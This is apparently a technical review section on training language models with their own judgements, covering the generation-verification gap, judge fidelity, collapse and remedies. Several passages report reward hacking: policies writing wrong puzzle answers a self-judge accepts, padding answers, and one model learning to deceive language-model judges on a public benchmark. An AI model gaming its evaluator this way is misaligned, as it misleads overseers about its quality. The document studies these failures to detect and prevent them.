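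A probability is a compressed version of a score. If the judge followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, its probability for an answer *y* against the dataset's answer $y_w$ would be

$$P = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_w)\big)$$

If three answers score 1, 3 and 5 points above the dataset's answer, a reward model separates each from the next by two points. Their probabilities of being preferred to the dataset's answer are 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99, so the first gap is 0.22 and the second only 0.04. The gaps also shrink among answers that are much worse than the dataset's. The policy therefore gets almost no reward for improving an answer unless that answer is already close in quality to the dataset's.

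Converting the probabilities back to log-odds would undo the compression only if the probabilities were accurate. Lee and colleagues argue that they are not, because a language model's probability for a token is not a reliable measure of confidence without further adjustment. A judge trained on letters is given the answer people chose, but not how much better it was. DPO requires only a ranking of two answers, which the judge produces by comparing them directly instead of comparing each with a third.

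The judge trained only on comparisons fell 7.3 points short of the reward model, about three standard errors. The best judge fell 3.8 points short, less than two standard errors, so the evidence that its rewards are worse is weaker.

### A judge that changes each round

Yuan and colleagues had the judge mark answers instead of comparing them. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests by imitating examples. The model in training samples four answers to each request and marks each answer out of five, with a short justification. The researchers then train it with DPO on several thousand pairs of highest- and lowest-marked answers. The resulting model writes and marks the answers for the next round, so the judge is fixed within a round and replaced between rounds.

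Judging this way takes more computation. With four answers and three sampled marks for each, the model writes 12 justifications per request, while SELF-JUDGE reads one letter for each order of a pair of answers. Lee and colleagues say this is why the marking method can't supply feedback on the policy's answers as training proceeds.

The first column of results is for the model after SFT on answers and judging examples, before any training on its own marks.

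| Test | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are each around three standard errors. In GPT-4's comparisons on a separate set of requests, the final model won 62.5%, the SFT model won 9.8%, and the rest were ties. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, the researchers' own majority votes showed the same trend.

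In the last two rows, however, accuracy on school mathematics and factual questions didn't rise in either round, and the fall on factual questions is probably too large to be chance. The final model won more often than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, but it scored 4.17 out of 10 on the harder MT-Bench subjects. Its answers had also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They attribute the small gains in reasoning to how few of the example requests involved it.

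The model improved when Yuan and colleagues trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but not when they trained it only on the answers with high marks.

Although the model marked its own answers, the training also relied on Claude 2, a model from another developer. Every 200 steps, the team saved a copy of the model and had Claude 2 compare the new copy's answers with those of the previous copy. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop training.

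### What a model can learn without outside information

A self-judge's verdict can be useful even though it adds no new facts, because a model that usually writes the wrong answer may recognise the right one when shown both.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and the judge picks the right answer with probability *a* when it sees one right and one wrong. If the policy writes two answers and keeps the one that the judge prefers, the kept answer is right with probability

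$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are right, and the second covers mixed pairs. Subtracting *p* gives the improvement:

$$p' - p = 2p(1-p)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *p* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.8, the kept answer is right 42.6% of the time, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The gain is zero if the judge guesses, or if the policy always gives the same answer, because the candidates are then identical.

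If training made the policy match the kept answers exactly, and the judge stayed equally accurate, repeating the process would raise accuracy from 30% to 43%, 57% and 72%. If the judge's accuracy *a* were 0.4, the policy's accuracy would instead fall to 26%, 22% and 19%. Over many rounds, the policy becomes always right on questions where the judge does better than chance, and always wrong where the judge does worse. If the judge does better than chance on 60% of the questions, the policy's accuracy levels off at 60%.

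Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this improvement for any task and any way of using the judge's scores. They call it the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the one that checks them, and *J* is the average quality of a set of answers. In the expression in square brackets, each answer's probability is multiplied by a weight *w*, which depends on the checker's score $\hat{u}_g$, and then rescaled. Keeping only the answers above a threshold is one choice of weight. Another is $e^{\hat{u}/\beta}$, which gives the best solution to the KL-limited objective behind DPO. In the example, the gap is 12.6 points.

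A positive gap means the model could improve by learning from the checker's verdicts, but only if training faithfully reproduces the reweighted answers. Song and colleagues measured the gap before any training, which avoids mistaking other effects for self-improvement. In one experiment, two models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap could account for, because fine-tuning had taught them to put the answer in the format the test required.

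One study tested base models on questions with known answers. Each model generated 128 answers per question and checked each one. Favouring the answers the model rated higher did not improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it, for very small models and for Llama 2 7B with nearly every way of checking, even though these models could solve some of the mathematics problems. SELF-JUDGE used the same Llama model successfully, but only after training it to judge, and on open-ended requests instead of mathematics.

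The gap also depended on the task. Qwen2-72B answered 41.45% of factual questions correctly, and checking its own answers added at most 0.28 points. If a model can't recall who wrote a book, reading its own guess gives it little help. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model was right 8.82% of the time. The gap there was 16.99 points, because checking the rows and columns of a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. Smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap on Sudoku, so a model can't always check an answer that is easy to check in principle.

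Combining different checking methods helped a little. For Qwen2-72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.08 to 2.51 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65 points.

### Sharpening and the ceiling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from a puzzle. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that training a model on its own output can't create information that the model didn't have. Their explanation is that the model has knowledge it can't easily use when writing, and that training makes this knowledge easier to reach. They call the process sharpening, which means moving a model's probability towards the answers to which it gives the highest self-reward:

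$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The self-reward can be a verdict, a mark or any other measure that uses only the starting model. Huang and colleagues use the simplest one in their proofs, the log-probability of the whole answer.

A model can fail to write the answer it rates highest. Suppose its basil advice begins with "Water" 60% of the time and "Check" 40%. After "Water" it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each full answer has a probability of 0.20. After "Check" it continues with "the soil" 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Water" and so doesn't produce its most likely answer. Scoring a finished answer is easy, but finding the best-scoring one can take an impractical amount of computation. Sampling many answers and training on the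 one with the highest score does part of that search in advance.

Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers and chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than picking the most likely word at each step. Training on answers chosen this way also improved the models they tried.

In the proofs by Huang and colleagues, the limit is coverage, which is how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. A judge can only choose from the answers the model samples. If the model writes the good basil answer 1% of the time, two samples include it about 2% of the time and 16 samples about 15% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the best samples works when coverage is sufficient, and that reinforcement learning can need less coverage if it deliberately explores unusual answers. These results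 assume that the self-reward is the log-probability, so they are only a guide to what happens with verdicts.

Both accounts predict a limit to how much this training can improve a model. With a frozen judge, training stops helping once the policy reliably writes the answers the judge prefers. If the preferred answer is wrong, training makes the policy give it more consistently. The limit should be low for factual questions and could be much higher for mathematics, where a model may be able to work out an answer from what it already knows.

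Song and colleagues found that the gap closed even when the judge changed between rounds, which might have been expected to raise the ceiling. They trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics and had each round's model check its own answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Training raised the model's chance of including a right answer when it could give only a few answers to each question, but lowered that chance when it could give many. The drop suggests that the model had stopped writing some rare correct answers. In the two-answer example, correct answers are lost in the same way on questions where the judge does worse than a coin toss.

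### When the judge is the starting policy

A year earlier, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) had run a strict version of the experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a small PaLM 2 model on helpful conversation and used a frozen copy of the same checkpoint as the judge. The judge had learned to follow instructions but had no special training in judging. People preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time. Because people did the rating, this is better evidence of improvement than a win rate from GPT-4.

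The judge marked each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average mark, weighted by the probability the judge gave each mark. If the judge split its probability equally between 7 and 8, the average was 7.5, or 0.44 after rescaling to a range from −1 to 1. So a judge's probabilities can work as rewards in some settings. Both teams used Anthropic's data on helpful conversations, but the SELF-JUDGE team used a different model and reinforcement learning algorithm, so the two results don't show that marks make better rewards than comparisons.

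On a summarisation task, the small PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, even though the test used only pairs on which people had been confident. A policy of the same size, trained with a reward model that had learned from the small model's labels, still beat the SFT model in 68% of people's comparisons. With labels from a much larger judge, which agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, the policy won 71% of comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant. A policy trained directly on the small judge's scores, without a reward model, won 74%.

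A weak judge can therefore be useful when its errors vary enough to cancel out. Length is a possible confounder because the policies trained on the larger judge's labels wrote longer answers than the SFT model, but they still outperformed it after the team adjusted for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, the improvement disappeared after that adjustment, whether the training labels came from a model or from people.

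### Reasoning tasks

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) applied self-judging to problems with checkable answers, so they could compare the judge's verdicts with the truth throughout training. Qwen2.5 7B solved the problems, and a frozen copy marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The judge received only the final answer, so the model being trained couldn't influence it with a persuasive explanation.

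One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With three of the four judge prompts the team tried, the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the fourth, the most explicit, the judge's rewards stayed close to the true ones, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

On simple integrals, the judge rejected about 10% of correct answers and accepted about 10% of incorrect ones. A correct answer then scores 0.9 on average and an incorrect one 0.1, so training still favours correct answers. The errors do more harm if they are concentrated. If the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind scores higher on average than a correct answer, and the policy will learn to write it.

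Simonds and colleagues also trained the model on 9,000 generated integrals and tested it on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. It scored 43%, which they report as an 8% improvement, and GPT-4o scored 42%. The exam has 20 problems, so a one-point lead is a fifth of a problem, and even a rise of 8 percentage points would be less than two problems. The practice problems were variants designed to resemble the exam's, which makes it harder to know how well the model would do on other integrals.

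Progress eventually stopped, and Simonds and colleagues attribute this to the frozen judge. Their explanation fits the predicted ceiling, but gains also stopped in Song and colleagues' experiment, where the judges changed every round.

Another result supports the idea that checking can be easier than solving. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam itself, but when it judged a different 7-billion-parameter model, that model's score rose from 50% to 67%. Here GPT-4o was judging another model's answers, not its own, and it was harder to fool than the small Qwen judge.

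### Judging one step at a time

Comparing whole solutions gives the model little information about where a long argument went wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model compare individual steps instead. At each point in a solution, the model writes six possible next steps and judges them in pairs. The steps with the most and fewest wins form a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the winner. Six candidates make 15 pairs, so a solution with eight steps takes at least 120 comparisons.

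The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, before and after three rounds of training. The whole-solution method, from Yuan and colleagues, grades each finished solution.

| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72 billion parameters, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
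| 72 billion parameters, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Judging single steps worked better at both model sizes, but the averages make this result look more certain than it is. Based on the percentages, two of the six tests appear to have only 30 and 40 problems. For the larger model, eight additional correct answers on those two tests account for about four-fifths of the average gain. The smaller model's rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH is more convincing, because that test normally has thousands of problems.

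Zhang and colleagues say that the model's judging also tended to improve during training, but their figures don't support this. The smaller model's accuracy as a judge was 92.8% before the first round and 92.2% after the last, and the larger model's was 95.6% both times. The smaller model had improved earlier, from 57.2% to 92.8%, through supervised fine-tuning on about 4,000 judging examples. OpenAI's o1 wrote those examples, and the team kept only the ones that agreed with a separate model trained to check reasoning steps. In the later rounds, the model was therefore learning from judgement it had picked up from o1 as much as from its own.

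### How much of the loop is the model's own

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision. The definition allows teacher models, reward models and other outside evaluators. A system can therefore count as self-improving even if it learns much from outside sources, and the ceiling that Song and Huang describe doesn't apply to what those sources add.

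| Method | What the judge does | Judge during training | Main outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF-JUDGE | Picks one of two answers | Frozen | People's choices, or GPT-4's ratings |
| Self-Rewarding | Marks an answer out of five | Replaced each round | Human-written and ranked answers; Claude 2's comparisons of saved versions |
| Google's direct method | Marks an answer from 1 to 10 | Frozen | Earlier instruction tuning |
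| Self-judged puzzles and integrals | Accepts or rejects an answer | Frozen | A prompt revised to reduce false acceptances |
| Step-by-step judging | Picks one of two steps | Replaced each round | o1's judgements and a step-checking model |

The outside input can enter before the loop, as when a developer trains the judge on labelled comparisons, or during it, as with Claude 2. To measure how much the loop itself contributed, a developer should compare the finished policy with the model as it stood after the last use of outside labels. For SELF-JUDGE on HH-Helpful, that means comparing 44.88% with the trained judge's own 20.26%, not with the ordinary SFT model's 24.75%.

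## How self-judged training fails and how to catch it

A wrong verdict trains the policy towards the worse answer. If the judge and the policy share weights, the same update also changes the judge, which may become more likely to repeat the mistake and so produce more wrong labels in the next round.

A frozen judge doesn't change when the policy is updated, so those updates can't make it better or worse. A live judge can get better or worse along with the policy, so a developer who uses one has to check which is happening.

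Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, explain both outcomes with gradients. A gradient lists how much a small change in each weight would change a loss. Let $g_{\text{answer}}$ be the gradient that training follows, which depends on the judge's labels, and let $g_{\text{judge}}$ be the gradient of a loss that measures the judge's mistakes. A small update of size η changes the judge's loss by roughly

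$$\Delta L_{\text{judge}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{judge}} \cdot g_{\text{answer}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the update improves the judge as well as the policy. If wrong labels distort the answer gradient so much that the product turns negative, the update makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single small step, but their explanation that the damage builds up over many rounds rests on experiments.

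### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu and colleagues measure the judge's reliability with self-reward fidelity, which is how closely a self-judge agrees with an outside evaluator on answers that the current policy writes:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}\big(1 - |\,o(x,y) - r(x,y)\,|\big)$$

Here *o* is the outside evaluator's score for answer *y* to request *x*, and *r* is the self-judge's score, both between 0 and 1. If each score is 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two scores match.

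The main experiments used requests from SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, and four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model went through three rounds of self-judged DPO, writing five answers per request and judging each one safe or unsafe. Answer quality was the share of answers that GPT-5, the outside evaluator, accepted.

Fidelity is a form of raw agreement, so lopsided labels can inflate it. Llama-3.1-8B started with a quality of 89.9% and a fidelity of 84.8%. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9%, even though its verdicts would be useless for training. If *q* is the share of good answers, *s* the share of good answers that the judge accepts and *t* the share of bad answers that it rejects, then

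$$\text{fidelity} = q\,s + (1-q)\,t$$

A developer should log *s* and *t* separately, because a high *s* can hide a very low *t* when most answers are good.

### A live judge and a frozen judge compared

Zhu and colleagues varied the starting fidelity of Llama-3.1-8B by flipping some of its correct verdicts in the first round. Flipping 5% of them lowered fidelity from 84.8% to 80.6%, flipping 10% lowered it to 76.3%, and flipping 15% lowered it to 72.1%. At each level, they ran one version with a live judge and one with a frozen judge. Both versions made the same first update, and the team flipped no verdicts after the first round. From the second round on, the live version judged with its current weights and the frozen version with the original model's weights.

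The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points.

| Starting fidelity | All three rounds, live judge | After the first round, live judge | After the first round, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.8% (unaltered) | +2.3 | n/a | n/a |
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Training with a live judge helped at a fidelity of 84.8%, made little difference at 80.6% and did clear harm at 76.3% and below. Most of the harm came after the first round, which accounts for only 0.5 points of the 13.3-point loss at 72.1%. At 76.3%, quality must have risen by about 1.1 points in the first round before falling by 7.2. A developer who checked only the first round would have concluded that the training was working.

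The comparison is strong evidence that a live judge can carry the effects of one bad round into later rounds, but weaker evidence that a frozen judge is safe. After the first round, the frozen version went back to the original model's unaltered verdicts, whereas a frozen judge that was right only 72.1% of the time would repeat its mistakes in every round. The flipped labels were also random, while a real judge's errors tend to favour particular kinds of answer.

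The fidelity level at which training becomes harmful depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started at a fidelity of 71.8%, and its answers got worse in every round. Correcting 10% or 20% of its wrong verdicts raised fidelity to 74.6% or 77.4%, but quality still stopped improving and sometimes fell. Quality improved steadily over one or two rounds only when about 30% were corrected, which raised fidelity to roughly 80%. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen-3-4B started at a fidelity of 78.5% and improved from 32.2% to 34.6%, even though that fidelity is close to the level at which the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B began to fail. A developer therefore can't treat 80% or 85% as a safe threshold for every model and task.

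These results have other limits. The judges scored single answers, so the experiments did not measure position bias or the other errors of pairwise verdicts. The standard was another language model, GPT-5, instead of people. Replacing GPT-5 with a small safety model on one collapsing run changed the final quality and fidelity by at most 1.4 points, but the two evaluators could share the same errors. The results also appear to come from single runs, so small differences between them may be chance.

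### A collapse on ordinary data

Over three rounds of ordinary self-judged training, with no labels altered, Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. The other three models improved on the same task, including Qwen-3-4B, which is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-3B.

The two final figures are almost equal. The formula gives this result for a judge that accepts everything, because fidelity equals *q* when *s* is 1 and *t* is 0. But a judge that guessed at random would also score close to 50% here, so telling the two apart requires the acceptance rate. Zhu and colleagues also found that manipulated training prompts could make otherwise stable runs collapse. In their longest runs of this kind, quality and fidelity again converged, which they interpret as a sign that the model can no longer tell good answers from its own bad ones.

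Measuring fidelity requires outside labels in every round. In Llama-3.1-8B's third round, fidelity was 91.1% on the full evaluation. Estimates from 32 labels averaged 90.5% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and estimates from 256 labels averaged 91.2% with a standard deviation of 1.1. Simple random sampling would normally give larger deviations, about 5.0 and 1.8 points, so a developer should plan for those. Detecting a fall from 84.8% to 76.3% between two rounds at the usual 95% threshold would take about 165 labelled answers per round, and detecting a fall from 84.8% to 80.6% would take about 620. A small weekly or monthly sample can therefore detect a collapse, but not the smaller fall at its start.

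### Longer answers

Some failures develop more slowly. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding rounds, the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then to 2,552. The judge's agreement with human rankings was also rising, so a fixed test of the judge did not reveal a problem. The team acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement in win rate. They also leave open whether their method can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

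Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the method with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also report the length-controlled win rate, which is the AlpacaEval score statistically corrected for answer length.

| Round | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,549 | 16.1% | 23.5% |
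| 1 | 1,916 | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 2,446 | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 2,871 | 28.4% | 24.0% |

After the first round, the ordinary win rate rose by 2.3 points while the length-controlled rate fell by 2.7. With only 805 requests, either change could be due to chance. But the answers also grew by half, with no clear gain in quality. A developer who watched only the ordinary win rate would have kept training.

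Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, limited this growth in length by changing how they chose training pairs. They paired the shortest answer from a group with marks near the top with the longest from a group near the bottom, instead of using the answers with the highest and lowest marks. A setting called ρ controls how wide the groups are. If the marks run from 3.0 to 5.0 and ρ is 0.1, the top group is everything from 4.8 up and the bottom group everything from 3.2 down. Over four rounds, average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. Without the rule in the last round, it would have reached 2,212.

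The rule needs tuning, and the team had to raise ρ to 0.4 in the last round to hold length steady. In a comparison run, setting ρ to 0.3 instead of zero shortened the answers from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.8%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%. If ρ is too high, training also starts to reject answers that need to be long to meet the request.

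### Policies that learn to fool the judge

A policy can also learn to produce answers that a judge overrates for reasons other than length. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that served as the standard, and then used the judges to train policies by reinforcement learning. When a judge gave marks without reasoning first, its marks for the policy's answers kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Comparing the two sets of marks reveals this kind of failure.

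The policies trained with reasoning judges were harder to catch, because gpt-oss-120b also gave them high marks. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark usually judged by GPT-4.1, which placed it above much stronger models. The policy had learned to write answers that deceive language-model judges, including judges not used in its training. A second language model is therefore not enough as a check, and people also have to read some of the highest-scoring answers.

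The judge and the policy were different models in this study, so shared weights did not cause the problem. The study shows that freezing a judge or using a separate one does not remove this risk. It also shows the limits of testing a judge in advance. After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects on the policies.

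### Using disagreement to weaken training

Several remedies use disagreement as a sign that a label may be wrong. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare successive versions of the model. Their judge doesn't write verdicts. It ranks answers by the implicit score from DPO, which is how much more likely training has made each answer. The current model and the previous round's model both rank five answers to each request, and *C* is the share of pairs that they put in the same order. The loss then mixes the labels with their reverse:

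$$L = C\, L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\, L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

This loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for the winner equals *C*, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. If the two models agree on 80% of pairs, the target is an 80% preference, a gap of 1.39, and training shrinks any larger gap. If they agree on half of the pairs, the labels have no effect.

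The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge. For the last column, an outside reward model with access to the correct answers ranked the answers.

| Model | Before | Plain self-rewarding, two rounds | CREAM, two rounds | Outside reward model, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 49.35% | 40.08% | 50.51% | 59.35% |
| Llama-3 | 80.24% | 80.71% | 83.37% | 82.12% |

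For Llama-2, CREAM prevented a 9-point fall but added only about one point to the starting accuracy, while outside labels added ten. It needs a second set of scores from the previous model for every answer, but this takes little extra compute because that model only has to read the answers. More seriously, two successive models can make the same mistake. Ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%, even though agreement between successive models reached 92%. In Zhu and colleagues' test on unaltered data, Llama-3.2-3B still fell to 56.4% with CREAM, compared with 45.4% without it.

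Wang and colleagues say that CREAM learns less from pairs on which the models disagree, but their algorithm averages *C* over the whole dataset and applies that average to every pair, so an uncertain pair gets the same weight as a clear one.

Zhou and colleagues instead compare a model's written verdict with its implicit DPO score. In plain self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of the new pairs in every round, the rate expected by chance. The written verdicts were only about 50% accurate on a standard test, so they were probably the main source of the disagreement. Their method, SCIR, adds a loss that reduces this disagreement and applies DPO only to pairs on which the two judgements already agree.

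After three rounds, SCIR had raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while plain self-rewarding left it at 10.7% and an outside reward model raised it to 15.9%. SCIR makes training more complicated, because the model judges each pair with two templates in both orders and discards the pairs on which its judgements conflict. The answers also grew from 953 to 1,941 characters, despite a penalty on length. If a model's written verdicts and its DPO scores both favour the same bad answer, training them to agree will make that error harder to detect.

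### Judging the judgements

Wu and colleagues tried to keep the judge improving by training it directly. The model marks each answer 11 times, with written reasons. For the answer whose marks vary most, the model compares its 11 judgements in pairs and picks the one in each pair that applies the marking criteria better. The best and worst judgements become a DPO pair for training the judge, alongside the usual pairs for training the policy.

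Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training the judge reached 35.5%. The gap between the two final results is about 1.6 standard errors if they are treated as independent, so the benefit of training the judge is uncertain. By the fourth round, the two judges also agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often (64.5% and 64.4%) when each picked its best and worst answers from seven.

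The method made some of the judge's biases worse. When comparing two judgements with different marks, the model chose the one with the higher mark 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round. The share of comparisons in which it chose whichever judgement came first also rose, from 44% to 68%. The average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say these biases held back further progress.

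It also takes a lot of computation. Judging seven answers 11 times each takes 77 judgements per request, and comparing 11 judgements in pairs, in both orders, adds as many as 110 more.

### Changing where the answers or the labels come from

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the preferred and rejected answers from past and future versions of the policy, instead of taking both from the same version. This could keep a clear contrast between the answers as the policy becomes more consistent. The risk is that labels may favour the newer answer just because it is newer. If the policy has started to get worse, such labels reinforce the decline.

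*Co-rewarding* (2026) attributes collapse to a "self-consistent illusion", in which a model's answers agree with one another but are wrong. According to Zhu and colleagues, the method takes rewards either from agreement across related questions or from a teacher that changes more slowly than the policy. Such a teacher is a compromise between a live judge and a frozen one. Developers often build one by averaging weights, for example by combining 99% of the teacher's weights with 1% of the policy's after each update. A single bad update then barely affects the teacher. But if the policy moves to a worse state and stays there, the teacher will have moved 63% of the way there after 100 updates. A slow teacher therefore gives the developer time to notice errors before they spread, but it doesn't stop them. It also requires memory for a second set of weights.

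### Limiting updates that alter verdicts

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy leaves the labels alone and restricts how training changes the weights. They take 16 fixed pairs of a request and an answer, and calculate which changes to the weights would alter the judge's verdicts on them. Each update Δ then loses part of its movement in those directions:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta$$

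The columns of *Q* are the directions that affect the 16 verdicts, and α sets what fraction of the update along those directions to remove. With α at 0.5, an update that would have raised the log-odds of a "safe" verdict by 0.4 raises them by about 0.2.

On unaltered data, this raised the final quality of Llama-3.2-3B from 45.4% to 84.4% and its fidelity from 44.4% to 67.9%. Both were still below their starting values of 88.6% and 71.8%, so the remedy prevented most of the damage, but it would have been better not to train the model on its own verdicts.

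The restriction lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points for the three models whose training was already working. With Llama-3.1-8B, it added 2.4% to the running time and 4.2 gigabytes to peak GPU memory, and raised peak CPU memory from 2 to 15 gigabytes. The method cannot distinguish changes that improve the judge from changes that harm it. Zhu and colleagues found that, of the changes it removed from Llama-3.1-8B in ordinary training, 45% would have made the judge more accurate and 40% less accurate, with the rest too close to call.

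Freezing the judge is simpler, and it worked nearly as well in the same experiment. Llama-3.1-8B reached a quality of 91.5% with a frozen judge, 91.9% with restricted updates and 92.2% with an ordinary live judge. The live judge therefore gained 0.7 points over the frozen one in three rounds when training went well, but in the experiment with altered labels it lost more than 12 points when the first round went wrong. A live judge might gain more over many more rounds, but a developer without regular outside labels has good reason to start with a frozen one.

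### Warning signs

A developer should save the weights after every round and compare each measurement with those for both the starting model and the previous round, because several small falls can add up to a large one. Each measurement that uses outside labels should use a fresh sample of the current policy's answers. For a pairwise judge, the developer should also measure fidelity on pairs, as the share of the judge's verdicts that match the outside labels.

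| What to log each round | What change means trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, with separate figures for good and bad answers | A fall larger than the sampling error, or a judge that accepts most bad answers | Stop, return to the last sound version, and continue with a frozen judge or retrain the judge on outside labels |
| The training judge's score and an outside evaluator's score | The first rises while the second stays level or falls | Stop and have people read the highest-scoring answers |
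| The highest-scoring answers themselves, read by people | The same device appears in answers to unrelated requests | Discard the affected rounds and correct the judge before training again |
| Average length, with ordinary and length-controlled win rates | Length and the ordinary rate rise while the controlled rate does not | Prefer the shorter of two answers with similar marks, and repeat the padding test |
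| Average mark, and the share of ties | Marks bunch near the maximum and ties become common | Use pairwise comparison or a finer scale |
| Share of verdicts for the answer shown first, and reversals when the order changes | The share moves away from 50%, or reversals increase | Judge in both orders, drop the pairs that reverse, and retrain the judge on balanced examples |
| Agreement between the current judge and the starting judge on the same pairs | Agreement falls, and outside labels favour the starting judge | Go back to the starting judge |
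| Agreement between written verdicts and DPO scores | It stays near 50% | Test both against outside labels before training on either |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers | It falls while win rates rise | Add such questions to the training requests, or stop at an earlier round |
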